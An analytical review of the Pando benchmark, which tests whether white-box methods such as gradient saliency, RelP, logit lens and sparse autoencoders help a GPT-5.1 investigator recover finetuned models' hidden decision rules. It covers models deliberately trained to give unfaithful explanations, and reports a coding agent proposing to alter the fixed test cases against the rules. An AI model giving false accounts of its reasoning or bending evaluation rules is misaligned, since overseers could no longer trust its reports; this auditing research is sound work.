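In the earlier example of a rule about fuel economy, the ten cases were enough to identify the field. Gradients that ranked fuel economy first would add little for the best predictor, but they could help GPT-5.1 by removing the need to search through ten fields. Gradients also come from the model's weights, so they may contain information that the cases lack. The accuracy scores don't show whether gradients help by removing the search or by adding information.

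There is some evidence that GPT-5.1 doesn't use all the information in the ten cases. Tree voting, which is also given only those cases, beat it by two to three and a half points on average, about as much as plain gradients added. Part of this lead comes from building into tree voting the fact that the rule is a shallow tree. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours improving an investigator. One of its changes was a two-line instruction to start with a simple rule and add complexity only if needed. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, although the instruction contained no information about any particular model. This gain is small relative to the noise in the measurement, so it is weaker evidence than the tree-voting result.

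The opposite case is a method whose output GPT-5.1 cannot interpret. An extreme example is a complete list of a model's two billion weights. The best possible predictor could work out every verdict from that list, but GPT-5.1 could do little with it.

### The comparison that Pando leaves out

Proposition 1 is about what a white-box method adds for someone who already has the model's explanation. Zhong and colleagues write that they keep the transcript and the explanation fixed across methods, but in their main comparison only the prefill investigator sees the explanation.

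| Comparison | With the method | Without the method |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | D, V and W | D and V |
| White-box method against the ten cases alone | D and W | D |
| White-box method against prefill | D and W | D and V |

This matters most in the faithful condition. A complete explanation would reduce the limit in Proposition 1 to zero, but a white-box method could still beat the investigator that sees only the ten cases, because neither has the explanation. This gain would be consistent with the proposition, because the relevant limit would be √(½ I(Y; W | D, X)), which does not condition on V and can be much larger.

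Even if prefill outperformed gradients, gradients could still add information to an explanation. For example, the explanation might name three of the four fields, while the gradients identify two, including the missing one. An investigator with both would know all four fields, even though gradients alone would do worse than the explanation alone.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, found that the way a model's activations are compared with a baseline can change the result. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a word's part of speech from those activations. The usual method scores the activations and the baseline separately, then subtracts one score from the other. Their method compares the baseline alone with the baseline and activations together. In the language model RoBERTa, the usual method suggested that part-of-speech information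 faded in the later layers. Their method showed that only the information available from the word itself faded, while the information from context remained.

The equivalent test in Pando would give one investigator the explanations and another the explanations plus a white-box output, with everything else the same. The coding agent's final investigator used both explanations and gradients, and it predicted better than the prefill investigator on models with unfaithful explanations. But it also had a rewritten prompt and a program-generated list of candidate rules, so the improvement cannot be credited to the gradients alone.

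## What each white-box method reads from the model

Zhong and colleagues test six kinds of white-box method in Pando. Each gives GPT-5.1 text about the ten known cases. Gradient saliency and relevance patching score the input words by their effect on the verdict. The logit lens, residual-stream similarity and sparse autoencoders describe the model's activations in words. Circuit tracing maps how some activations affect others.

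### Gradient saliency

Gemma receives text as tokens and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. After its last layer it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next. Gradient saliency uses the difference between two of these logits:

Δ(x) = logit_yes(x) − logit_no(x)

If Δ is positive, the model prefers yes for case x. The score of token t is the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to that token's embedding e_t:

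s_t(x) = ‖∂Δ(x)/∂e_t‖₂

The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, and its length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high score means that a slight change to the embedding could shift the verdict a lot. Since a field can take up several tokens, the method adds up their scores:

field score = Σ s_t(x), over all tokens t in the field

GPT-5.1 receives the token and field scores for each of the ten cases, along with each field's average over all ten. The prompt includes a note that fields with higher scores are more likely to be part of the rule.

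The score is a length, so it has no sign. It can show that a car's condition matters, but not whether used cars get a yes or a no, or where any cut-offs lie. GPT-5.1 has to work these out from the ten verdicts. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. A real car is either new or used, and the model's response to a full switch between them may differ from what the gradient suggests.

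### Relevance patching

Activation patching measures how a model's verdict changes when one component's activation is replaced. Researchers run the model on a prompt about a used car and again on one about a new car, then copy the component's activation from the second run into the first. If the verdict changes, the component carried information that affected it. This is slow because every component needs its own run. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once, multiplying each difference in activation by a gradient.

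Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, propose relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different multiplier, ρ:

estimated effect = (n_patch − n_original) · ρ

Here n_original and n_patch are the component's activations in the two runs. The multiplier comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the credit for it among each layer's inputs. In practice, this mostly means computing a gradient while treating some parts of the network as constants. RelP holds constant the scaling factor in the normalisation layers and, in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the weights that set how much each token contributes.

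RelP treats activation functions the same way. For example, GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At x = −0.75, Φ(x) is 0.227 and the output is −0.17, but the slope is almost exactly zero, so a plain gradient would give this unit almost no credit for its output. RelP holds Φ(x) constant, so it uses 0.227 in place of the slope.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared two shortcuts, attribution patching and RelP, with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model had to work out who received an object. In the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on the other models they tried, including Gemma-2-2B, whose instruction-following version Zhong and colleagues finetune.

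Pando uses the modified backward pass from RelP without patching anything in. It scores each token and adds up the scores within a field, as it does with plain gradients. The figure of 0.956 therefore doesn't show how well RelP identifies important fields, which needs a separate test.

### Lenses, features and circuits

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. At each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix called the unembedding to get the logits for the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix after each layer to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. Zhong and colleagues apply it at the last token of the input, just before the verdict. GPT-5.1 receives the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and the layer where the choice between yes and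 no settles.

Residual-stream similarity compares the same running list with each token's input embedding. It uses cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. GPT-5.1 receives the 30 tokens with the most similar embeddings at each layer.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature has one meaning, such as "car brands". Zhong and colleagues use Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, with feature descriptions that a language model wrote. A model has far too many active features to list them all, so they tried five ways of choosing:

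- the most strongly active features
- the features with the largest estimated effect on yes-minus-no, according to gradients
- a variant of this that uses the difference between the average yes case and the average no case
- features that are strongly active here but rare in general
- the same strong but rare features, keeping only those with descriptions that contain words such as "brand" or "price"

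The second option is the autoencoder method used in the main comparison. For each feature, GPT-5.1 is given a description and a number that shows how strongly the feature pushes towards yes or no.

Circuit tracing uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Each prediction goes through a small number of features, and linking these features across layers gives a graph that runs from the input tokens to the verdict. Each node has a description and a strength, and each link has a weight that shows whether one feature strengthens or weakens another. The graphs are very large, so Zhong and colleagues keep only the features related to the input fields and cut the text to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's input limit.

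### One used BMW

Zhong and colleagues show the output of several methods for a single decision. The model has a depth-1 rule that outputs yes for used cars and no for new ones. The car is a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259, and the model outputs yes.

| Method | Part of the output for this car |
|---|---|
| RelP | condition 7.85, price 6.82, year 4.80, horsepower 3.74, and so on down to colour 0.91 |
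| Logit lens | layer 3: mostly punctuation; layer 12: "yes", "Yes"; layer 24: "yes", "YES", "no" |
| Autoencoder features with the largest effect | "code structure and related programming concepts"; "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions" |
| Autoencoder features filtered by keyword | "references to specific car models and features"; "references to the BMW brand and its products"; "describing condition" |

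RelP ranks the right field first, but only narrowly. Condition scores 7.85, and price scores 6.82 despite having no effect on this model's verdict. RelP adds up the scores of a field's tokens, and a price takes more tokens to write than "used" does, so long fields probably start with an advantage. Averages over the car-buying models support this. When a field plays no part in the rule, price averages 7.3 and condition averages 2.5, so 6.82 is ordinary for price and 7.85 is high for condition. GPT-5.1 receives only the two similar scores, not these averages.

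The scores from a single case can also mislead. In the earlier example of a model that accepts cars with low fuel economy, RelP gave fuel economy a score of 43.1 for one rejected car, and the next-highest field scored 17.0. For one accepted car, fuel economy scored only 2.5, behind price, horsepower and year. Over all ten cases, fuel economy averaged 20.7 and horsepower 9.8, so averaging identified the right field.

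The logit lens in this example mainly shows the verdict, which the investigator already has. The filtered autoencoder list includes the right answer, a feature described as "describing condition", but it is one of about 137 features for this one car, and its score of 40.6 is well below the 172.1 for specific car models. The list doesn't show that the verdict depends on condition rather than brand.

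Sometimes GPT-5.1 guesses wrong even when the white-box method has picked out the right fields. It left horsepower out of its guess about the depth-3 model described earlier, although RelP had given the three true fields the highest averages, with horsepower second.

### Testing the scores directly

Zhong and colleagues also analysed the scores directly, to separate the quality of a method's output from GPT-5.1's skill in reading it. They used the 80 car-buying models that never learned to give explanations and calculated a score for each field in each of the ten cases. For gradients and RelP, this is the field score described above. For the logit lens, it is the average logit of the field's name, such as "condition". For the autoencoders, it is the total activation of all features whose descriptions mention the field.

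A further analysis examines what makes these scores high or low, using the five fields with two possible values. The scores could depend on field identity, if "condition" scores high in every model, whatever the rule. They could also depend on the field's value, if "BMW" scores higher than "Toyota", or on membership in the rule, which is what an investigator wants to know. The analysis measures the share of the variation in the scores (R²) that field identity explains, then how much the value adds, and then how much membership adds.

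| Method | Field identity | Added by value | Added by membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Autoencoder, most active features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Autoencoder, strong but rare features | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, largest effect by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

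Membership comes last in this calculation, so its share includes only variation that the other two leave unexplained. The order should make little difference here, because the researchers chose each model's fields at random and no field is much more likely than another to be in a rule.

Each cell below gives the field's average score when it is outside the rule, then its average when it is in the rule. The autoencoder column counts how often the descriptions of strong but rare features mention the field.

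| Field | RelP | Gradient saliency | Logit lens | Autoencoder mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 3.0, 10.2 | 14.7, 41.9 | −9.9, −9.5 | 4.6, 4.9 |
| Colour | 1.8, 10.0 | 8.4, 25.8 | −4.2, −3.7 | 0, 0 |
| Condition | 2.5, 9.0 | 14.8, 34.5 | −4.0, −3.3 | 110.2, 123.2 |
| Price | 7.3, 15.7 | 45.6, 211.0 | −1.7, −0.9 | 19.1, 23.0 |

The logit lens gives price a higher score than brand whether or not either one matters. Condition always gets the most mentions with the autoencoder. RelP scores for brand, colour and condition are several times higher when the field is in the rule than when it isn't, and scores for price are about twice as high.

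The table also suggests why RelP might be more useful than plain gradients. With plain gradients, price averages a score of 45.6 when it is outside the rule, higher than brand, colour or condition when they are inside it. An investigator who picked the highest-scoring field could easily choose price by mistake. With RelP, price averages 7.3 when it is outside the rule, lower than every relevant field in the table. These are averages over different models, so the order can differ within any one of them.

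Zhong and colleagues also used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each score separates models that use a field from models that don't. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case from a model that uses the field scores higher than one from a model that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | Average AUC over ten fields | Range |
|---|---|---|
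| RelP | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Logit lens | 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.65 |
| Autoencoder variants | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.57 |

RelP and gradients did well on every field, including the numeric ones. Their AUC somewhat overstates how well they would work in an investigation, because it compares the same field across many models, while an investigator has one model and has to compare different fields.

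The logit lens's AUC of 0.22 for colour is odd because it means that the word "colour" usually scored lower in models that used colour than in models that didn't. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a bias that the original Gemma already had, but a bias that is the same in every model would give an AUC of 0.5. Only about 20 of the 80 models use any particular field, so a few unusual models may be responsible. The average score for "colour" was slightly higher in the models that used it.

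### Representing a field and using it

Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradient methods show how a model uses a field, while the other tools mostly show which fields it represents. A model represents a car's brand if its activations contain information about the brand, and it uses the brand if changing it could change the verdict. Gemma had learned that BMW is a make of car before it was finetuned to buy used cars, so a feature for BMW can be active in the finetuned model even if the brand no longer affects the verdict.

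This explanation fits the logit lens and the strong but rare autoencoder features, where field identity accounts for a third to a half of the variation. It fits the other autoencoder scores less well, since field identity explains 10% of the variation for the most active features and almost none for the features with the largest effect. Those features also do not show which fields the model represents, because their descriptions hardly ever mention anything about cars.

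The autoencoder's poor scores may be due to the feature descriptions rather than the features themselves. The scores depend on matching words in these descriptions, which another language model wrote. If a feature carries the decision about condition but is described as "references to legal or structured standards", it adds nothing to the score for condition. A field that no description mentions always scores zero, which gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the features contain. Zhong and colleagues infer from the poor scores that autoencoder features do not break up the gradient well, but the test can't distinguish bad features from bad descriptions. It does show that the text GPT-5.1 received contained little information about which fields mattered.

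The analysis also leaves out residual-stream similarity and circuit tracing. Omitting circuit tracing matters more because it follows links all the way to the verdict, so in principle it should show what information the model uses. Its weak results in Pando could come from the labels, the missing parts of the graph, or the difficulty of reading 200,000 tokens of it, and may have little to do with the difference between what a model represents and what it uses.

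Gradients have a built-in advantage in this comparison. Zhong and colleagues define an important field as one that can change the verdict, and a gradient directly measures how sensitive the verdict is to the input. The logit lens and the autoencoders were not designed to measure that sensitivity.

### Tools made for a different model

One objection to the results is that the autoencoders and transcoders were trained on the original Gemma 2, not the finetuned models, so they might have no feature for a rule that the model learned during finetuning.

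The finetuning changed only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer, which weakens this objection a little. The feed-forward layers that the transcoders imitate kept their original weights, although they received different inputs.

Zhong and colleagues offer a different reply. They trained new models on a four-to-one mixture of car decisions and general text, to keep the models' features closer to the originals. The general text was web pages in one version and examples of following instructions in the other. If the tools had failed because finetuning disturbed the features, the tools should have done better on these models. The table shows average held-out accuracy on 60 models of each type, with rules of depth 1 to 3.

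| Training data | Ten cases alone | RelP | Logit lens | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car decisions only | 80.3% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| With instruction examples | 83.0% | 86.3% | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| With web pages | 78.4% | 87.0% | 82.8% | 80.1% |

The autoencoder stayed close to the baseline in all three. Zhong and colleagues say the same of every method not based on gradients, but the logit lens beat the baseline by 4.4 points on the models trained with web pages. With only 60 models, that difference could be noise. Their table for this check does not include circuit tracing.

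A more serious weakness is that the mixing doesn't seem to have kept the models close to the original Gemma. Wang and colleagues tested one mixed model for each depth and type of text. On ordinary conversation, those trained with instruction examples scored 19% to 23% below the original, and those trained with web pages scored 37% to 38% below. The models trained only on car decisions, at the same depths, scored 10% to 15% below. A judge could also tell the mixed models' reasoning from the original's at least 96% of the time. If mixing made the models less like the original, the check can't show how the tools would perform on a well-preserved model.

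The 80 models that Wang and colleagues retrained with preference optimisation are a better test, since they stayed closer to the original. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Four measures of how well a model had recovered explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. The link was weaker for circuit tracing and depended on individual models. There was no reliable link for the autoencoder method and almost none for plain gradients. These are correlations, but they suggest that damage from training partly explains why the logit lens performed poorly. They give less support to that explanation for the autoencoder method.

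Neither check retrained the tools themselves, which would be the most direct answer to the objection.

### Fields that line up with words

Pando's format also favours gradients. Each field has its own words in the input, so adding up token scores gives one number per field, and the list closely resembles the answer the investigator needs. If a model instead rejected any car whose seller sounded dishonest, gradients might highlight a dozen words across the advertisement, and the investigator would still have to work out what they had in common. A feature described as "evasive language" could be much more helpful.

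Zhong and colleagues suggest testing rules that depend on unstated or combined features. They also argue that if most tools fail in such a simple setting, they are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This argument is convincing for tools that should find simple settings easier, but less so for autoencoders, which might have their greatest advantage when the important property is abstract and not expressed by any single word.

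Later work on finetuned classifiers gives some evidence about abstract properties. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finetuned a small Qwen model on six yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam, toxic comments and sarcasm, and then tried to recover a short rule for the model's decisions, mainly using the Jacobian lens. This relative of the logit lens multiplies a layer's activation by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer usually affects the last layer, and then applies the unembedding.

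J-Miner builds a rule in four steps:

1. It takes the three highest-scoring words at each chosen layer and token, and drops words that name the task or its labels.
2. It records which of these words appear anywhere in the readout for each message.
3. It keeps the 16 words whose appearance differs most between messages the classifier labelled yes and messages it labelled no.
4. It gives each word a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights to predict the verdict.

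Averaged over the six tasks, the rule predicted 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on new messages when it used one word and 88.8% when it used 16. A rule built the same way from 16 words in the messages themselves predicted 71.7%. Only 9.8% of the useful readings from the lens were words that also appeared in the message. In one film comment, the lens returned "amazing" at the word "soooo". Gradients would have pointed to "soooo" without indicating how the model interpreted it.

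The ordinary logit lens also worked. On four of the tasks, the rules averaged 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with the logit lens and 91.7% with autoencoders trained on the task. The same kinds of tools barely helped in Pando, but these results show that the activations they read can contain information that predicts a model's decisions.

However, J-Miner had far more decisions to learn from. For the six yes-or-no tasks, it used between 1,194 and 2,400 of the classifier's decisions to choose the words and set their weights, while GPT-5.1 gets ten. The lens supplies many candidate words, and the decisions show which matter. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' reading, because a tool that shows only what a model represents can still help if the investigator has enough decisions to find out what the model uses. The success of the task-trained autoencoders is also weak evidence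 on whether retraining would have helped in Pando, since the untrained logit lens did almost as well.

The tasks also differ in whether a model can represent a feature without using it. A classifier that detects negative film reviews will both represent "bad" and use it, because the word is relevant to the task. Under Zhong and colleagues' random rules, a model can represent a car's brand without using it. When Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 words but set the weights from the correct labels instead of the classifier's decisions, the rule still predicted 88.7% of those decisions. Much of the rule therefore describes the task and would probably suit any good classifier.

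The classifier's mistakes are more revealing, since a rule that described only the task would not reproduce them. The classifier disagreed with the correct label on 281 messages. J-Miner's rule agreed with the classifier on 66.2% of these, compared with 50.9% for the rule built from the messages' own words. The version of J-Miner's rule with weights from the correct labels agreed on 63.7%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of words.

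Gao and colleagues also tested whether the classifier uses what the lens finds. They took the word with the most influence on the rule's prediction, deleted the parts of the message where the lens had found it, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. The score did so 12.5 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words. In one toxic comment, the lens had returned "hate" at "dark" and "shameless", and removing those two words changed the classifier's verdict to non-toxic. This is evidence that the classifier used the deleted words, but deleting them also switched off three other words in the rule, so the effect can't be attributed to "hate" alone.

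## Which methods predict the models' decisions

In Pando, the most accurate investigators used a model's explanations when these were faithful, and its gradients when the explanations were missing or false. The table shows the average held-out accuracy that Zhong and colleagues report, in per cent. Each figure covers 240 models. The ± gives a 90% confidence interval, which reflects chance in the choice of models and rules.

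| Method | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 |
| Prefill | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Ten cases alone | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |
| Tree voting | 77.1 ± 2.2 | 76.3 ± 2.2 | 78.5 ± 2.1 |

The other white-box methods (the logit lens, residual-stream similarity, autoencoder features and circuit tracing) never beat the baseline of ten cases alone by more than half a point. They scored 73% to 75% without explanations, 71% to 74% with faithful ones and about 75% with unfaithful ones. Circuit tracing did worst, scoring 2.3 points below the baseline with faithful explanations. Zhong and colleagues tried 18 investigators and reported the best version of each method in their main results, so a poor choice of version is unlikely to explain these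 scores.

Zhong and colleagues give higher figures on the project's website, such as 81.7% for RelP without explanations. They apparently counted the ten known cases as correct predictions, since 0.9 × 79.7 + 10 = 81.7.

### Which differences are larger than the noise

The intervals are wide mostly because some models are much easier to predict than others. The interval of ±2.3 points implies that accuracy with the ten cases alone has a standard deviation of about 22 points across models. Within each condition, every method uses the same models and the same ten cases, so a model that is easy to predict raises every method's score. Comparing the methods model by model would remove much of this variation, but Zhong and colleagues give intervals only for each method's average.

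A cautious alternative is to treat the methods' errors as unrelated and combine their intervals. For RelP and the ten cases without explanations, the combined interval is √(2.1² + 2.3²), or 3.1 points. This table shows each method's lead over the ten cases alone, with the intervals combined in this way.

| Method | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | +4.7 ± 3.1 | +6.4 ± 3.0 | +3.7 ± 3.1 |
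| Gradient saliency | +2.9 ± 3.2 | +2.8 ± 3.2 | +2.6 ± 3.2 |
| Prefill | +1.4 ± 3.3 | +8.8 ± 3.0 | −1.9 ± 3.3 |

RelP's lead is larger than the noise in every condition. Plain gradients' lead is too small to be certain in any one condition, but it averages 2.8 ± 1.8 points over all three, which is fairly good evidence of a real effect. Prefill clearly helps when the explanations are faithful, but its lead over RelP in that condition is 2.4 ± 2.8 points, so these figures alone don't show that faithful explanations are more useful than RelP.

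Comparisons across columns need more care, because each condition has its own models with their own random rules. Tree voting doesn't use explanations, yet it scored 2.2 points higher on the unfaithful models than on the faithful ones, possibly because the unfaithful models' rules were a little easier. Differences of about two points between conditions therefore mean little, and a method's lead over the baseline in the same condition is more informative than its raw score.

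### What the explanations add

Prefill gained 8.8 points from faithful explanations and lost 1.9 from unfaithful ones. Zhong and colleagues treat this gap as confirmation that the explanation training worked.

GPT-5.1's field F1, the score for naming the right fields, fell from 64.2% with the ten cases alone to 56.2% when it also saw the unfaithful explanations. This drop of 8.0 points is larger than its combined interval of 5.8. Accuracy also fell, but the drop was within the noise.

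GPT-5.1 also named the fields from the false explanations more often than expected by chance. In the unfaithful condition, the prefill investigator's rules mentioned a distractor field 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected if its mistakes had been spread evenly over all the irrelevant fields. The investigators that never saw the explanations showed no significant bias toward the distractor fields. With RelP, for example, the rate was 5.7%, compared with an expected 5.1%.

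However, GPT-5.1 did not simply copy the false reasons. If it had, it would have named distractor fields far more often than 21.8% of the time, and its accuracy would have been close to 50%, because the distractor rule is independent of the verdicts. It presumably rejected many of the stated reasons because they contradicted the verdicts it was shown.

The loss in accuracy also varies a lot. Judging by the averages that Zhong and colleagues publish for separate scenarios, false explanations lowered accuracy by about five points for the film models, half a point for the car models and almost nothing for the policy models. On two further sets of car models, trained with different wordings, the loss was 4.8 and 2.1 points. False explanations lowered accuracy in most of these comparisons, but the benchmark doesn't give a precise estimate of the loss.

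### Why faithful explanations give only 82%

Prefill scores lower in the faithful condition than the nearly 100% one might expect, given that the model learned to state its true reasons. Zhong and colleagues do not analyse the shortfall, but the test's design suggests two causes.

Each explanation covers only one path through the tree. Even someone who read ten complete explanations would not know the verdict at an endpoint that none of the ten cases reached. If a tree of depth d sends cases to its 2^d endpoints equally often, the chance that a new case lands on an unseen endpoint is:

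(1 − 1/2^d)^10

An investigator who was always right about the endpoints it had seen, and guessed on the rest, would get these scores:

| Depth | New cases at an unseen endpoint | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 6% | 97% |
| 3 | 26% | 87% |
| 4 | 52% | 74% |

The average is about 89%, so the limited number of paths could account for more than half of the shortfall. This estimate is rough because the real splits are only approximately even and a good investigator could sometimes do better than guessing.

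The other likely cause is the ten-token limit, which cuts off long explanations before they reach the last test. The field F1 of 80.5% in this condition fits that explanation, since it shows that GPT-5.1 often missed a field or named a wrong one even when the explanations were faithful. On the car models, this score stayed fairly stable when Zhong and colleagues changed the number of cases. More cases should have raised it if a lack of cases had been the main obstacle to naming the fields. Testing longer continuations on the same models would settle the question.

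Smaller errors probably add to the shortfall. A model can break its own rule in up to 5% of cases, its explanations may sometimes be wrong despite the training, and GPT-4.1 can misapply a correct rule.

### Models that never learned to explain

Prefill scored 1.4 points above the baseline on models that had learned only to answer yes or no, a difference within the noise. However, the researchers noticed that asking these models for a reason sometimes reveals relevant information. For example, one model refused a car "because it is not a 2015 black", and its rule does depend on the colour, though not on the year.

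Any benefit from prefill seems limited to simple rules. Prefill scored 2.6 points higher than the ten cases alone at depth 1 and 3.2 points higher at depth 2, but the two were almost equal at depths 3 and 4.

Some of the more impressive examples in the paper are misleading. In one, a model with a rule about fuel economy appears to explain a refusal with "no, because the mpg is 35". The automated search produced the investigator used in this example, which first computed gradient scores. If one field scored more than 1.5 times as high as the next, it wrote that field into the prefill. Fuel economy scored well above that threshold for this car, so the model probably supplied only the words "is 35".

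### Finding the fields and finding the rule

RelP had a much larger advantage in identifying fields than in predicting verdicts. Without explanations, its field F1 averaged 78.4%, compared with 73.6% for gradients, 65.7% for prefill and 61.6% for the ten cases alone. The other white-box methods scored between 60% and 63%. RelP's lead over the ten cases alone was 16.8 points in field F1, compared with 4.7 points in verdict accuracy.

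The next table breaks down the results without explanations by depth. Each cell gives accuracy, then field F1, in per cent.

| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 96.6, 98.6 | 90.4, 90.2 | 70.9, 67.9 | 60.8, 56.7 |
| Gradient saliency | 96.6, 97.5 | 87.7, 83.7 | 68.5, 64.9 | 58.6, 48.3 |
| Prefill | 97.0, 97.8 | 87.1, 79.3 | 64.2, 44.8 | 57.3, 40.9 |
| Ten cases alone | 94.4, 92.5 | 83.9, 75.5 | 64.5, 44.5 | 57.2, 34.0 |
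| Tree voting | 97.3, 93.0 | 86.6, 76.2 | 66.2, 57.8 | 58.2, 45.0 |

At depth 1, almost every method scores near the maximum. A single test separates the yes decisions from the no decisions, and ten cases are usually enough to find it. At depth 4, all the methods that use GPT-5.1 score between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. Nearest-neighbour prediction, which does not look for a rule, scores 59.0%, and only RelP beats it, by less than two points.

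RelP still gives GPT-5.1 useful information about these deep rules. At depth 4, 80.8% of the fields in its guessed rules were correct, and the rules included 46.2% of the true fields, or just under two of the four. With the ten cases alone, 50.1% of the named fields were correct, compared with about 40% for fields picked at random. But a depth-4 tree has 15 tests, each with its own cut-off, so knowing two of its fields isn't enough to tell which combinations lead to a yes.

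Wang and colleagues examined the rules of 80 car-buying models from the no-explanation condition and found that depth is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The verdicts at a tree's endpoints are random, so sometimes both outcomes of a test lead to the same verdict and the test makes no difference. One depth-3 tree depended only on whether the car was used, and all nine methods they ran on it scored 100%. They also calculated how well the best possible single-field rule would predict each model's verdicts.

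| Depth | Average accuracy of the best one-field rule | Models whose verdicts one field fully explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

Half of the depth-2 models are therefore really depth-1 models. Every method was best at predicting the models that a one-field rule described well. This helps explain why the scores vary most at depth 2, where easy and hard rules are mixed.

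At depth 4, a rule with one well-chosen field would score about 70%, roughly ten points more than RelP achieved. The comparison is a little unfair, because Wang and colleagues chose the best such rule using all 100 verdicts, while an investigator has ten. Still, it shows that the investigators failed to find even good approximations to the deepest rules.

### Fewer or more cases

RelP is most useful when the investigator has seen very few decisions. With three cases instead of ten, it led the baseline by 10.1 to 10.3 points in the no-explanation and unfaithful conditions. All the methods improved with more cases, and the gaps between them narrowed, which fits the theoretical limit on what internal access can add. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same from 3 to 50 cases, so using ten cases did not determine which method performed best.

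The practical value of RelP therefore depends on how hard it is to observe the model's decisions. An auditor who can run a model thousands of times could collect more cases instead. RelP would matter more if each case were hard to collect, or if the auditor had only a short record of past decisions and could not create new ones.

### Other scenarios and wordings

The results were fairly consistent across the three scenarios, so the subject of the decision seems to matter little. Each method's accuracy varied by less than five points between scenarios. Without explanations, RelP was more accurate than the ten cases alone by 6.2 points for cars, 3.4 for films and 4.6 for policy violations.

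Zhong and colleagues also trained two new sets of 240 car-buying models each, one on a single fixed sentence format and the other on a plain list of fields and values. Unlike the main benchmark, these tests used the same format as the training. Each cell below gives accuracy for the sentence format, then for the list.

| Method | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 76.4, 76.8 | 76.2, 75.8 | 75.6, 78.2 |
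| Gradient saliency | 74.7, 77.9 | 76.9, 76.6 | 75.7, 76.3 |
| Prefill | 74.2, 74.5 | 81.3, 82.2 | 69.7, 70.1 |
| Ten cases alone | 74.2, 71.6 | 73.2, 74.2 | 74.5, 72.2 |

RelP and plain gradients beat the ten cases alone in all six comparisons, though sometimes by as little as half a point. This supports the main finding that gradient methods help.

RelP led plain gradients by 1.1 to 3.6 points in the main benchmark, but this advantage did not carry over. Plain gradients did better in four of the six comparisons, and the two methods' overall averages differed by less than 0.2 points. Zhong and colleagues describe RelP as giving the largest gains, but the evidence is stronger for gradient methods in general than for RelP in particular.

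With the new models, prefill also beat RelP in the faithful condition, by 5.1 and 6.4 points, which are larger margins than in the main results. The results from all three sets of models make it likely that faithful explanations help GPT-5.1 more than RelP does.

### An automated search for a better investigator

To test whether a better investigator was easy to find, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, search for one. It produced and tested 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for roughly $600, starting from an investigator that combined prefill with plain gradients and scored 78.0%. It could change the code and the prompts, but it had to use the same ten cases as the other investigators. When it proposed altering the cases to see how the model would respond, the researchers told it this was against the rules.

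The agent made its first improvement within five minutes by replacing plain gradients with RelP, which added 0.8 points. Comparing each field's values in the yes and no cases then added 0.7 points. After 21 experiments, progress had stalled, and the researchers told the agent to try more radical approaches. It then wrote a program that searched the highest-scoring fields for one-field rules that fitted the ten cases. GPT-5.1 received these rules as candidates. The agent later rewrote the prompt as a series of steps, including one to check the rule against every example.

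The final investigator beat RelP alone by a small margin. Each cell gives accuracy, then field F1.

| Models | RelP | Final investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, no explanation | 80.7, 80.1 | 82.7, 85.0 |
| Films and policy, no explanation | 79.2, 77.5 | 80.6, 80.5 |
| All scenarios, unfaithful | 78.7, 75.6 | 79.5, 77.5 |

Accuracy improves by about one to two points, mostly within the confidence intervals. The agent developed its variants on car-buying models without explanations, so the other two rows are the fairer test, and the gains there are smaller. Field F1 improves somewhat more, by two to five points.

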